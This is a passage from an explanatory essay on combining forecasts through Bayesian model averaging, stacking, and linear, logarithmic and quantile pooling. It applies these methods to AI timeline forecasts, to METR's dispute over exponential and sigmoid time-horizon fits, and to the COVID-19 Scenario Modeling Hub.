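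- *M-open*: the forecaster knows that the true model is not on the list and can't write it down, perhaps because it is too complicated.

In an M-closed problem, exactly one of the listed models is true and each model's weight is the probability that it is the true one, so averaging over models is as sound as averaging over a partition of scenarios. In the other two cases, Bayesian model averaging eventually puts all its weight on the listed model that predicts best, as it did with A.

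Forecasts of advanced AI are M-open. Nobody believes that the length of tasks AI can do follows an exact exponential curve, or that the 33 parameters of the AI Futures Model describe everything that affects AI research. The probability that any of these models is true is close to zero, but a forecaster can still ask which is most useful.

Clarke and Yao (2023), in *A Cheat Sheet for Bayesian Prediction*, use "M-open" more strictly, for problems in which there may be no true model. One of their examples is the complete works of Shakespeare, treated as a sequence of letters. No analysis of that sequence would let anyone produce a 155th sonnet. The stricter meaning matters for AI because a model's past scores are a guide to its future ones if a stable process produces the data, even if nobody can describe that process. They may be a poor guide if AI companies keep changing how they build AI.

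Bayesian model averaging can go wrong even in M-closed problems, because of the priors inside the models. Most models contain unknown quantities, such as a growth rate, and need a prior distribution for each. In an example from Yao and colleagues, a quantity probably lies between −1 and 1 and has a bell-curve prior with a standard deviation of 10. Raising the standard deviation to 1,000 barely changes the model's forecasts, because both priors are almost flat between −1 and 1. But it cuts the model's weight relative to the others roughly a hundredfold, because the model now spreads its probability over a much wider range of values that the data rule out. Forecasters often choose such widths casually, to show that they have no strong opinion.

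### Choosing the weights that predict best

Stacking avoids the question of which model is true. David Wolpert proposed it in 1992 for combining single-number predictions, and Yao and colleagues extended it to whole probability distributions. The forecaster leaves out one observation, fits every model to the others, and records the probability that each model gives to the one left out. After doing this for every observation, the forecaster chooses the weights w₁ to w_K that maximise

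Σᵢ log( w₁p₁(yᵢ) + w₂p₂(yᵢ) + … + w_K p_K(yᵢ) )

where pₖ(yᵢ) is the probability that model k gave to observation i when fitted to the rest. The weights can't be negative and must sum to 1. The formula is the total logarithmic score of the mixture. Leaving each observation out stops a very flexible model from earning weight by memorising the data.

Models A and B have nothing to fit, so leaving a toss out makes no difference to them. If A has weight w, the mixture gives heads a probability of 0.4w + 0.7(1 − w), which is 0.7 − 0.3w. The total score for 50 heads and 50 tails is

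50 ln(0.7 − 0.3w) + 50 ln(0.3 + 0.3w)

The mixture's score is highest when it gives heads and tails a probability of 0.5 each, so w is two thirds. The mixture then scores −69.3 over the 100 tosses, compared with −71.4 for A alone and −78.0 for B alone. Stacking would have given the same weights after 10 tosses or 10,000, as long as half were heads.

A's weight of two thirds is its share of the mixture, not the probability that A is true. If the coin is fair, A and B are both false. The weight can also depend heavily on which other models are available. Adding the third model, with its 0.5 chance of heads, leaves the best possible score at −69.3. A forecaster could now reach that score by giving the third model all the weight, by giving it none and keeping A at two thirds, or by choosing any mix of these two weightings. Many different weights therefore produce the same best forecast, which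 would make no sense if the weights were probabilities that the models are true.

A mixture of A and B also can't give heads a probability below 0.4 or above 0.7. If the coin had landed heads 20 times in 100, stacking would have given all the weight to A and forecast 0.4. The same would happen with a set of AI forecasts whose dates were all too late because they shared a growth rate, as Cotra's biological anchors did. Stacking would give the most weight to the earliest date, but it couldn't move the forecast any earlier.

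### How the two methods compare in experiments

Yao and colleagues tested both methods on data simulated from known distributions. In one experiment, the data came from a bell curve with a mean of 3.4 and a standard deviation of 1. The eight candidate models were bell curves of the same width with whole-number means from 1 to 8, so none matched the true curve. They repeated the simulation 500 times and scored the combined forecasts on 200 new observations.

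Model averaging settled on the curve with a mean of 3, while stacking mixed several curves. Stacking scored better except with extremely small samples, and its eventual advantage is roughly 0.07 per observation in logarithmic score. Compared with a perfect forecast, the curve centred on 3 loses 0.08 per observation. A mixture with 60 percent weight on that curve and 40 percent on the curve centred on 4 loses about 0.01, because it has the right mean and is only slightly too wide.

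Yao and colleagues then fixed the sample at 15 observations and added increasing numbers of copies of the curve centred on 4. Because each copy had its own prior weight, model averaging gave that curve more total weight and predicted worse. Stacking was unaffected, apart from small numerical variations, because a copy adds nothing new to mix. With so few observations, a few copies are enough to worsen the model-averaged forecast. If the 15 observations average 3.4, the likelihood ratio for a mean of 3 over a mean of 4 is only about 4.5 to 1, so five copies of the wrong curve would outweigh the better one. Stacking therefore offers an alternative to the similarity corrections that climate researchers use for models with shared code.

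A second set of experiments used linear regression, which predicts an outcome from a weighted sum of other measurements. The true equation had 15 measurements, and in the M-open version each of the 15 models used only one. Yao and colleagues ran the test 100 times, with samples of 5 to 200 observations, and stacking predicted best at nearly every size. Model averaging did better than picking a single model in small samples, but in larger ones it effectively picked a single model too, so its advantage disappeared.

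In the M-closed version, the first model used one measurement, the second used two, and so on up to the last, which used all 15 and was therefore true. Model averaging should have done well. With large samples, almost every other method gave the true model a weight of 1, but model averaging did not, and its forecasts were much worse. Yao and colleagues blame the priors inside the models. The result is a useful warning, but it reflects one choice of priors, and better ones would presumably have helped.

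Minka's remedy, adding the combination itself to the list, also has a practical drawback. Yao and colleagues compared stacking with fitting one large model that estimated the weights and the component models' parameters together. With three component models and 4 to 50 observations, the large model predicted worse than stacking because it had too many parameters for so little data. It also took about 30 times as long to run.

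Their largest real example came from Bangladesh, where natural arsenic contaminates many wells. They used eight models to predict which of 3,020 households with unsafe wells would switch to a safer one. Most of the stacking weight went to a flexible model that let the effects of distance and arsenic follow curves. A plain model with straight-line effects got 0.09, which is its share of the combined prediction, not the probability that the effects are really straight lines. The plain model is a special case of the flexible one, but including it still helped because the flexible model behaved oddly for households very close to a safe well, where flexible curves often go wrong. Mixing in the plain model reduced this problem.

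### When model averaging does better

Suppose the coin has a 0.4 chance of heads, so that A is true, and it lands heads 45 times in 100. A run of 100 tosses would produce at least that many heads about 18 percent of the time. Model averaging gives A nearly all the weight and forecasts 0.4, the correct value. Stacking gives A five sixths of the weight and forecasts 0.45, because it fits its weights to the extra heads. That error lowers the expected score on the next toss by about 0.005. If the coin is instead fair, averaging's forecast of 0.4 lowers the expected score by about 0.020, four times as much. Stacking is therefore safer for a forecaster who doesn't know whether the list contains the true model, while averaging is better for one who has good reason to think it does.

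Averaging also works better with very little data. After three heads in three tosses, stacking gives B all the weight and puts the chance of heads at 0.7. Averaging gives B a weight of 0.84 and puts the chance at 0.65, because three heads aren't strong evidence against A. With a single observation, stacking normally gives all the weight to the model that assigned that observation the highest probability, however narrow the margin. Yao and colleagues acknowledge that stacking is unstable in small samples. In one of their tests, scores on left-out data were a poor guide to scores on new data when there were fewer than five observations per estimated parameter.

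In comments published with the paper in *Bayesian Analysis* in 2018, the statisticians Peter Grünwald and Rianne de Heide welcomed stacking for M-open problems but questioned using the logarithmic score to choose the weights. A mixture of individually poor models can earn a good logarithmic score and still predict badly by other measures, such as the squared error of its mean. Weights that maximise the logarithmic score may therefore not be the best ones for a ministry that cares about average unemployment. The formula allows other scores, but the forecaster has to decide which one matters before calculating the weights.

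Time series pose another difficulty, because predicting a left-out observation from those on both sides is much easier than predicting the future. A model could be very good at filling gaps and hopeless at forecasting. The usual solution is to fit each model only to earlier data and score it on what came next, as the economists John Geweke and Gianni Amisano did when they chose weights for economic models. This is a fairer test, but it produces fewer scores.

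### Weights that change with circumstances

Ordinary stacking gives each model one weight for all occasions, which wastes information if different models are good at different things. Suppose model C gives a probability of 0.9 to the actual outcome of each short software task and 0.5 to that of each long one, while model D does the reverse. If half the tasks are short, stacking gives each model a weight of one half. The mixture gives a probability of 0.7 to the actual outcome of every task, for an average log score of −0.36. Using C for short tasks and D for long ones raises the average to −0.11.

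Some of the same statisticians later developed *hierarchical stacking*, in which the weights can vary with circumstances such as the length of a task. Calculating separate weights for every kind of task would make the small-sample problem worse, so the method pulls the weights for each kind towards the overall average, most strongly where there are few outcomes. A kind of task with 500 outcomes mostly gets its own weights, while one with three gets weights close to the average.

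Hierarchical stacking would suit AI forecasting well in principle, because a curve that extends recent trends may deserve most of the weight for next year, while a model with economic limits may deserve more for 2040. But to learn the right weights for 15-year forecasts, forecasters need the outcomes of earlier 15-year forecasts. Without them, hierarchical stacking would mostly reuse the weights that worked for one-year forecasts, and nobody knows whether those suit longer ones.

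### Why AI forecasts are hard to stack

Stacking needs many scored outcomes, and the most important AI forecasts have very few. The arrival of the first automated coder, for example, would provide at most one. A forecaster could stack the AI Futures Project's three methods on that event only after it happened, when the forecast was no longer needed, and all the weight would go to whichever method had given the actual date the highest probability.

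Even yearly forecasts can take decades to distinguish between two models. If one model's logarithmic score is better by an average of 0.05 per outcome, model averaging needs about 60 outcomes to move from equal priors to odds of 20 to 1 in its favor. With one outcome a year, that would take until the 2080s.

Without observed outcomes, model averaging returns the priors, and stacking has no score to maximise. Clarke and Yao discuss a famous competition to guess the weight of an ox, treating the 787 valid guesses as forecasts from 787 private models. They had no earlier guesses to score, so they give everyone equal weight, and the average was close to the true figure. This worked because people guessed separately and their errors largely cancelled. AI forecasters read one another's work and often share inputs, so an equally weighted average of their forecasts is less likely to be accurate.

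Short-run measurements of AI are far more plentiful. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, used the results of 26 AI systems on 228 software tasks to re-estimate their time horizons at 50 percent success. METR's standard method assumes that difficulty rises linearly with the logarithm of the time a person needs. Fithian let the relationship bend, and found that tasks taking people 30 minutes were barely harder for AI than tasks taking two minutes. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to 30 minutes was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. The new estimates predicted held-out results better on several scoring rules.

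A forecaster could stack rival models on data like these, but would have to be careful about what counts as a separate outcome. METR runs each AI system on each task six times. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that on tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third and failed every time on another third. Six runs of such a task contain little more information than one. If the forecaster leaves out one run but fits the models to the other five, those five nearly reveal the missing result, so the forecaster has to leave out the whole task.

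Repetition distorts model averaging differently. If someone tossed the coin 50 times and mistakenly recorded every toss twice, the odds on A would rise from 28 to 1 to 794 to 1. The stacking weights would stay at two thirds and one third, but they would appear to rest on twice as much evidence as they did.

Even with good data, this kind of scoring shows only how well a model predicts today's AI on today's tasks, not which trend will continue. For example, *Think Fast* used data up to April 2026 to predict that AI's time horizon without written reasoning could exceed 7 minutes by 2028 and reach 30 minutes by the end of the decade. According to *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon*, GPT-6 Astra's horizon is already between 8 minutes and an hour, and probably between 15 and 40 minutes.

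### An exponential or a sigmoid

A dispute in 2026 over METR's time horizons shows how two models can agree about the past and disagree enormously about the future. METR reported in March 2025 that the 50 percent time horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, argued in February 2026 that a *sigmoid* was at least as plausible. A sigmoid is an S-shaped curve that starts out almost exactly exponential, then slows and levels off:

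h(t) = L / (1 + e^(−r(t − t₀)))

Here h is the time horizon, L is its ceiling, r sets the speed of growth and t₀ is the date when the horizon reaches half its ceiling. After that date, called the inflection point, growth slows.

The table compares an exponential with two sigmoids that have very different ceilings. All three start at about one hour and initially double every four months. The numbers are invented, and horizons are in hours.

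| Months | Exponential | Sigmoid with a ceiling of 1,024 | Sigmoid with a ceiling of 64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 8 | 4 | 4.0 | 3.8 |
| 16 | 16 | 15.8 | 12.8 |
| 24 | 64 | 60 | 32 |
| 32 | 256 | 205 | 51 |
| 40 | 1,024 | 512 | 60 |

For the first 16 months, the three curves are within about 20 percent of one another, much less than the error in METR's measurements. *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that plausible mistakes in the human completion times could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, though the doubling time hardly changed. The curves would get nearly equal scores on those 16 months, so model averaging would leave the weights close to the priors, and stacking would barely distinguish one set of weights from another. After 40 months, however, the forecasts range from 60 to 1,024 hours.

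METR rejects the sigmoid partly because, with data only from the early part of the curve, small changes in the measurements produce very different ceilings. It also argues that growth shows no sign of slowing. Both are good reasons not to trust a fitted ceiling, but they don't rule one out, because a sigmoid with a high enough ceiling would show no sign of slowing yet.

Ge and colleagues fitted their sigmoid curve to METR's results for 15 leading models, from GPT-2 in 2019 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025. They found an inflection point on 6 June 2025, so growth was already slowing. The sigmoid's average squared error was 27, compared with 340 for METR's exponential.

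That comparison unfairly favours the sigmoid. Ge and colleagues chose their curve to minimise the squared error in the horizon itself, while METR minimised the squared error in its logarithm. On METR's measure, mistaking two seconds for four is as bad as mistaking one hour for two. On Ge and colleagues' measure, the first mistake barely counts, so the curve mainly has to fit the few most recent models. The sigmoid also has three adjustable numbers to the exponential's two, and they scored it on the same data they used to fit it. They acknowledge all of this, and say they wanted to show how fragile the exponential forecast was rather than offer a rigorous one of their own.

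Ge and colleagues give no figure for the ceiling, but a sigmoid is at half its ceiling at the inflection point, so doubling METR's measurements from around that date gives a rough estimate. tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*, lists 1 hour 32 minutes for o3, released that April, and 1 hour 50 minutes for Grok 4, released in July, which puts the ceiling between 3.1 and 3.7 hours. The table shows what METR has measured since.

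| METR result published | Model | 50 percent time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | GPT-5 | 2 hours 17 minutes |
| December 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5 | About 5 hours |
| February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | About 12 hours |
| November 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | About a working week |

AI had probably passed the 3.7-hour ceiling before the paper came out, because METR had published its result for Opus 4.5 seven weeks earlier. Ge and colleagues didn't include that result. One noisy measurement might not have settled the matter, but Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, gives a 95 percent confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours for Opus 4.6, and even the low end is well above the ceiling.

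The later figures are less precise. METR has warned since May 2026 that its older set of tasks can't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. When METR (2026) enlarged that set in January, it had measured human times for only 5 of the 31 tasks longer than eight hours and estimated the rest. It published results on a new set of much longer and more open-ended tasks in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). GPT-6 Astra's horizon of a working week comes from *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), which cites a report by The Information. The report also gives a doubling time of about 3.6 months. If a working week is 40 hours, this horizon is more than ten times the sigmoid's ceiling.

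Ge and colleagues also had a more elaborate model that multiplied two sigmoids, one for the underlying language models and one for their ability to reason step by step, which companies began training in 2024. When one technology levels off, another can take over and keep the total growing. The model's forecast followed METR's exponential until about July 2026 and then flattened unless a new breakthrough arrived. By November METR had seen no flattening. Exponential growth could still depend on a succession of breakthroughs, but the model could not forecast when the next one would come.

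The old exponential's forecast was also too low. Cotra calculated in early 2026 that the 2019–2025 trend implied a horizon of somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of the year. She chose a median of 24 hours to allow for faster recent growth, with an 80th percentile of 40 hours. The reported horizon of a working week is at about her 80th percentile and at least twice what the old trend implied. Stacking the sigmoid and the old exponential on this one result would give the exponential all the weight, and the combined forecast would still be too low.

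Model averaging would also need an error distribution for each curve, because neither curve as plotted is a probability distribution. Suppose the exponential implied 18 hours and the sigmoid 3.4, each with a normally distributed error measured in doublings. If the standard deviation is one doubling, a result of 40 hours favours the exponential by nearly 300 to 1. If it is two doublings, the odds are only about 4 to 1. The strength of the evidence against the sigmoid therefore depends on how much error its makers would have allowed for, which they didn't state.

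Weights calculated from these tasks may not apply to other kinds of work. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that AI models designed evaluations in the November tests, and METR's staff judged none of them useful. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares extrapolations of METR's trend with data on real work inside OpenAI and Google. For September 2026, Naam's extrapolation gives a horizon of 26.7 hours at 80 percent success, 133 times OpenAI's own central estimate and 177 times Google's. These ratios imply company estimates of about 12 and 9 minutes.

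Naam concludes that the exponential forecasts are badly misleading. Naam's stronger evidence is that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than the extrapolations predicted, although this is only four months of data from one company. The low level on messy work is weaker evidence because it is compatible with rapid growth. A forecaster who wants to know when AI could run a research project should score the rival curves on results like OpenAI's, even though METR's tasks provide a much longer record.

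## Averaging probabilities, odds or dates

Bayesian model averaging and stacking use different weights, but both take a weighted average of probabilities. For mutually exclusive scenarios, the law of total probability requires that kind of average. If exactly one of two equally likely scenarios will happen, and a milestone has a 90 percent chance in one and a 50 percent chance in the other, the milestone's chance is 70 percent. No such law applies when the 90 and 50 percent are forecasts from two models or two people. A forecaster can average the probabilities, the odds or, for forecasts of a date, the quantiles, and the answers can be very different.

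### Three kinds of average

The *linear pool* is the weighted average of the probabilities, as in a mixture.

The *logarithmic pool* averages logarithms of probabilities instead, then rescales the results so that the probabilities of all outcomes sum to 1. For a yes-or-no question, this is the same as taking the geometric mean of the odds, where the odds are p / (1 − p):

log(pooled odds) = w₁ log(odds₁) + w₂ log(odds₂) + … + wₙ log(oddsₙ)

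A forecast of 90 percent has odds of 9, and one of 50 percent has odds of 1. With equal weights, the pooled odds are √(9 × 1) = 3, or a probability of 75 percent, while the linear pool gives 70 percent.

*Quantile averaging* combines whole distributions. The 10 percent quantile of a date forecast is the date by which the forecaster sees a 10 percent chance that advanced AI will have arrived. The method averages everyone's 10 percent quantiles to get a combined one, then does the same for every other percentage.

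Suppose two models forecast when AI will reach a milestone. Both forecasts are bell curves with a standard deviation of two years, but one centres on 2028 and the other on 2044.

| | Linear pool | Quantile average |
|---|---|---|
| Shape | Two peaks, at 2028 and 2044 | One peak, at 2036 |
| Mean | 2036 | 2036 |
| Standard deviation | 8.2 years | 2 years |
| Chance of arrival by 2032 | 49% | 2% |
| Chance of arrival within a year of 2036 | 0.02% | 38% |

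The two methods always give the same mean, but here quantile averaging puts most of the probability around a date to which both models give almost no probability. The logarithmic pool gives the same single peak here because the two forecasts are equally wide. If the earlier forecast had a standard deviation of one year and the later one four, the logarithmic pool would centre on about 2029, because it gives more weight to the narrower forecast, while the quantile average would still centre on 2036.

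A planner who thinks one of the models is right, but can't tell which, should use the linear pool and prepare for a roughly even chance of arrival by 2032. Quantile averaging makes sense if both models are noisy estimates of the same date, so that their errors partly cancel. That is hard to believe here, because two models with independent errors of the stated size would almost never give dates 16 years apart. At least one of them must be wrong about something important, and averaging their dates hides the disagreement.

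*Context-dependent representation of within- and between-model uncertainty* (Howerton, Runge and colleagues, 2023) tested this distinction with a simulated epidemic in a population of 1,000. Some models assumed that immunity fades, so people could catch the disease again, and others assumed that it lasts. The models with lasting immunity predicted at most 1,000 infections in a year, while those with fading immunity had a peak in probability between 1,500 and 2,000. Quantile averaging moved that upper peak to between 1,000 and 1,500. The linear pool scored better than quantile averaging for 84 percent of the simulated outcomes.

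The result was different for the worst single week of the epidemic, which comes before immunity has time to fade. For that week, the models differed mainly in how fast the disease spreads, and quantile averaging scored better for 54 percent of outcomes. When the true speed was the average of the models' speeds, that share rose to 71 percent. The best way to average the same models can therefore depend on the question.

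Quantile averaging is also difficult when an event may never happen. Cotra's biological anchors forecast assigned a 10 percent probability to requirements being too high to meet this century, so it has no 95 percent quantile before 2100 to average with other forecasts'. A linear pool can still combine the probabilities of arrival by any given year.

### Why two people disagree

The best way to average opinions depends on what each person knows. Suppose two people start at 50 percent and look at some evidence, after which one is at 90 percent and the other is still at 50 percent.

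| Why they differ | Best combined forecast |
|---|---|
| One of them is right, and nobody knows which | 70% |
| They saw the same evidence, and each misjudged its strength at random | About 75% |
| The second person saw no relevant evidence | 90% |
| The second person saw everything the first did, plus evidence that cancels it | 50% |

No formula that uses only the numbers 90 and 50 can distinguish these cases. If the two people can talk, they will usually do better by sharing their evidence than by choosing an average.

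The choice matters most when someone gives a very low probability. *Average probabilities, not log odds* considers a person who hears 10 percent from one expert and 1 percent from another and doesn't know which to trust. Averaging the probabilities gives 5.5 percent, while taking the geometric mean of the odds gives 3.2 percent. If exactly one expert is right, and each is equally likely to be, 5.5 percent is correct.

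The linear pool almost ignores how low the lower forecast is. If one expert says 20 percent and the other lowers their forecast from 0.1 to 0.01 percent, the linear pool stays at about 10 percent, while the geometric mean of odds falls from 1.6 to 0.5 percent. The geometric mean's sensitivity to low forecasts is an advantage if the second expert has excellent evidence, but a serious problem if they are merely overconfident. A single forecast of zero makes the logarithmic pool zero, whatever the other forecasts are.

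The logarithmic pool also gives the same result whether people update on shared evidence before or after pooling. Suppose both people, whose odds are 9 and 1, learn something that triples the odds. If they update first, their odds become 27 and 3, and the geometric mean is 9, or 90 percent. If they pool first, the geometric mean is 3, which the evidence triples to 9. The linear pool gives 86 percent if they update first and 87.5 percent if they pool first.

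For scenarios, this discrepancy comes from mistakenly leaving the weights unchanged when new evidence arrives. Evidence that favours the milestone also favours the scenario in which the milestone is more likely. Suppose the evidence had a 90 percent chance of appearing if the milestone is coming and a 30 percent chance if it isn't. The scenario weights then move from 0.50 and 0.50 to 0.58 and 0.42, and the averaged probability is 87.5 percent whether the update comes before or after the averaging.

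A weakness of the logarithmic pool is that its answer can depend on how the question divides the possibilities. Suppose two people each give AI a 50 percent chance of reaching a milestone by 2040. One splits this into 40 percent before 2030 and 10 percent in the 2030s, and the other into 10 percent and 40 percent. Pooling their answers to the yes-or-no question gives 50 percent. But pooling all three outcomes (before 2030, in the 2030s, and later or never) gives 0.2, 0.2 and 0.5. These add up to 0.9, so after rescaling, the chance of arrival by 2040 is 0.4/0.9, or 44 percent. The linear pool gives 50 percent either way.

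### Why a pool of good forecasts is too cautious

Ranjan and Gneiting (2010), in *Combining probability forecasts*, proved that a linear pool (a weighted average) of two or more different, calibrated probability forecasts is never calibrated, provided that each has some weight. Gneiting and Ranjan (2011), in *Combining Predictive Distributions*, extended the result to forecasts of quantities and showed that the pooled distribution is always too wide.

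The proof uses the position of each outcome within a forecast, which is the share of the forecast's probability that lies below the outcome. If a forecaster is calibrated, these positions spread evenly between 0 and 1 over many forecasts, so a tenth of outcomes land in the lowest tenth of the distribution. An outcome's position in a linear pool is the weighted average of its positions in the component forecasts. When the forecasts differ, a high position in one often goes with a lower position in another, so the averages bunch around the middle and too few outcomes land in the tails.

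For example, suppose an AI company's growth is the sum of two independent and equally variable parts, one from consumers and one from businesses. One analyst knows the consumer part in advance, the other knows the business part, and both are well calibrated. Averaging their forecasts equally gives a distribution whose middle half contains the outcome 75 percent of the time, when a calibrated forecast's would contain it 50 percent of the time. Someone who knew both parts would know the growth rate exactly, so the pooled distribution is much wider than the analysts' combined knowledge justifies.

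Changing the weights can't solve this, because the pool is too wide as long as both calibrated forecasts have some weight. Quantile averaging doesn't necessarily solve it either. In an example from *A Kernel Score Perspective on Forecast Disagreement and the Linear Pool* (2024), the linear pool of three forecasts has an average variance of 4.2 and the quantile average 3.5, but the mean squared error of both is only 2.8. Quantile averaging is still the better choice there, and some weather forecasters have adopted it for this reason. *A framework for probabilistic weather forecast post-processing across models and lead times* reports that averaging the probabilities from weather models that were already well calibrated made the combined forecast too wide.

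The theorem also covers forecasts of when something will happen, as *Combining predictive distributions for time-to-event outcomes in meteorology* (2025) notes, so it applies to pooled AI timelines if the individual timelines are calibrated. If they are too narrow, the extra width from pooling helps. Gneiting and Ranjan think this is one reason linear pools do so well in practice.

The theorem is not an objection to averaging over scenarios, because a forecast for one scenario only needs to be calibrated when that scenario occurs. Suppose fast and slow progress are equally common over many similar cases, and the milestone follows 90 percent of the time after fast progress and 50 percent of the time after slow progress. The milestone then happens in 70 percent of all cases, so the mixture's forecast of 70 percent is calibrated. With dates, the wide gap between a 2028 peak and a 2044 peak reflects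 real uncertainty about which scenario is coming, and narrowing the mixture would make it overconfident.

### Extremising

The usual remedy for an underconfident pooled forecast is *extremising*, which pushes the combined probability towards 0 or 1. A common method is to raise the pooled odds to a power greater than 1.

The example of the two experts in the opening section shows why this can work. Their independent tests both came out positive, and each expert said 80 percent, or odds of 4 to 1. The correct probability was 94 percent, or odds of 16 to 1. Squaring the pooled odds of 4 gives 16, because it counts both tests instead of one.

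Baron, Mellers and colleagues (2014), in *Two Reasons to Make Aggregated Probability Forecasts More Extreme*, give a second reason to move averaged forecasts away from 50 percent. Probabilities can't go below 0 or above 100 percent, so when the true value is close to either limit, random errors have more room on the side nearer 50 percent and pull the average that way. This affects averages of probabilities more than averages of log odds.

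Evidence from real forecasts supports extremising. *Combining Multiple Probability Predictions Using a Simple Logit Model* (Satopää, Baron and colleagues, 2014) used forecasts from more than 1,300 people on 69 geopolitical questions. An extremised geometric mean of odds beat several standard methods, and the power that scored best was between about 1.2 and 3.9. That is a wide range, since a pooled forecast of 70 percent becomes 73 percent with a power of 1.2 and 96 percent with a power of 3.9.

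The right power depends on how much the forecasters' evidence overlaps. If both experts had seen the same test result, 80 percent would be correct, and extremising it to 94 percent would lower the expected logarithmic score by about 0.11. If they had seen independent tests, leaving it at 80 percent would lower the expected score by about 0.08. AI forecasters use many of the same benchmarks and sometimes defer to one another, as Kokotajlo did to Lifland, so a power suited to independent experts would probably make their pooled forecast overconfident.

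Extremising can push a forecast the wrong way. Suppose an event has a 10 percent chance before anyone looks at evidence, and two experts each find independent evidence that multiplies the odds by four. The starting odds are 1/9, so each expert reaches odds of 4/9, or 31 percent. Together their evidence gives odds of 16/9, or 64 percent. But extremising by squaring the pooled odds of 4/9 gives 16/81, or 16 percent. Squaring moves the probability away from 50 percent, when it should move away from the 10 percent starting point. Many questions about advanced AI concern events without an agreed starting probability, so it's not obvious which way to move the forecast.

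A forecaster also shouldn't extremise a scenario mixture. Squaring the odds of the 70 percent forecast gives 84 percent, even though the event happens 70 percent of the time. Learning which scenario is coming would justify a more extreme forecast, but averaging the scenarios doesn't provide that information.

Gneiting and Ranjan discuss more flexible corrections, including one that adjusts the width of each component before averaging and one that reshapes the pooled distribution afterwards. Forecasters have to fit these corrections to past outcomes, so they face the same shortage of data as with stacking.

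### The COVID-19 Scenario Modeling Hub

Epidemiologists have tested several of these methods on a large set of real scenario forecasts. The US COVID-19 Scenario Modeling Hub, formed in December 2020, asked research teams to project cases, hospitalisations and deaths 3 to 12 months ahead. Nearly every round had four scenarios, which combined two uncertainties, each at two levels, such as high or low vaccine uptake and a more or less transmissible variant. Four to nine teams ran their own models under every scenario and submitted 23 quantiles for each week.

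The Hub pooled the models separately for each scenario and gave the scenarios no probabilities. From the fourth round it used a *trimmed linear pool*. For any number of cases, each model gives a probability that the true figure will be that number or lower. The Hub dropped the highest and lowest of these probabilities and averaged the rest with equal weights, which keeps one unusual model from widening the combined distribution. The organisers preferred linear pooling because they saw the models as different hypotheses about the epidemic, not noisy copies of one forecast.

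*Evaluation of the US COVID-19 Scenario Modeling Hub for informing pandemic response* (Howerton, Contamin and colleagues, 2023) assesses the 14 rounds the Hub released between February 2021 and November 2022. The table shows how often the outcome fell within a range that should have contained it 95 percent of the time.

| Outcome | Median single model | Trimmed linear pool |
|---|---|---|
| Cases | 40% | 79% |
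| Hospitalisations | 42% | 80% |
| Deaths | 42% | 78% |

Pooling nearly doubled the coverage, but the ranges were still too narrow. The individual models were so overconfident that the extra width was an improvement.

Wide ranges can achieve good coverage without being useful, so Howerton and colleagues also used the *weighted interval score*, which penalises a forecast for the width of its ranges and for outcomes that fall outside them. On this score, the trimmed linear pool beat both the untrimmed version and quantile averaging that takes the median of the models' quantiles instead of the mean. The trimmed pool ranked first in 19 of 42 comparisons (one for each outcome in each round) and in the top three in 39.

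The pool's penalties were 39 to 58 percent lower than those of a simple forecast that the numbers would not change. They were 41 to 104 percent higher than those of a separate project's four-week forecasts, but that project's forecasters had much more recent data for most of each period.

To calculate these scores, Howerton and colleagues had to decide what to do when a scenario's assumptions turned out to be false. If a scenario assumes 80 percent vaccine coverage and only 70 percent of people get vaccinated, a bad projection may result from the false assumption or from a flaw in the model. They therefore discarded every week after an unanticipated variant had become dominant, which removed 79 of 400 weeks. Such variants disrupted 7 of the 14 rounds, on average 22 weeks after the projections began. For the remaining weeks, they kept the scenario whose assumptions about vaccines and variants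 were closest to reality. If they couldn't tell which of two scenarios was closer, they kept both with equal weight. This left 31 percent of the original combinations of scenario and week.

The scenarios closest to reality scored best in only 24 of the 42 comparisons, although they should have done so consistently if the models had been sound. In the others, a projection based on worse assumptions scored better, presumably because its errors offset each other. In the rounds on the Delta variant, the assumptions about how easily Delta spread covered most later estimates, but the projections were the worst of any period. Howerton and colleagues suggest this was because vaccine protection faded faster than expected and people changed their behaviour. Pooling could do little to correct errors that most of the models shared.

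Choosing the closest scenario afterwards is a fair way to test the models, but nobody could have used it to forecast at the time. In *Ensemble2*, Bay, St-Onge and colleagues (2024) instead combined all four scenarios into one forecast by taking the median of the scenarios at each quantile. They tried this with each of the Hub's methods for pooling the models. The table gives the coverage for a round in early 2022, during the Omicron wave.

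| Method for pooling the models | Outcomes within 50% ranges | Outcomes within 95% ranges |
|---|---|---|
| Median of quantiles | 36% | 74% |
| Trimmed linear pool | 60% | 94% |
| Untrimmed linear pool | 76% | 99% |

The pattern was similar over ten rounds. The quantile method was slightly overconfident, the untrimmed pool was underconfident, and the trimmed pool was about right except in the two Delta rounds.

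Bay and colleagues combine scenarios without using scenario probabilities, so their method differs from the averaging rule. It assumes that reality will lie between the scenarios, which is reasonable if they are high and low guesses about vaccine uptake. With four scenarios, the median is halfway between the middle two, so the highest and lowest have no direct effect. Making the worst scenario ten times as deadly wouldn't change the forecast. For AI scenarios in which progress either takes off or stalls, using the median would discard the futures that matter most and could put the forecast in a gap between them. Bay and colleagues recommend averaging probabilities, or leaving some scenarios out, when the scenarios aren't meant to bracket reality. They would also exclude scenarios that nobody expects to happen and are included only to compare policies.

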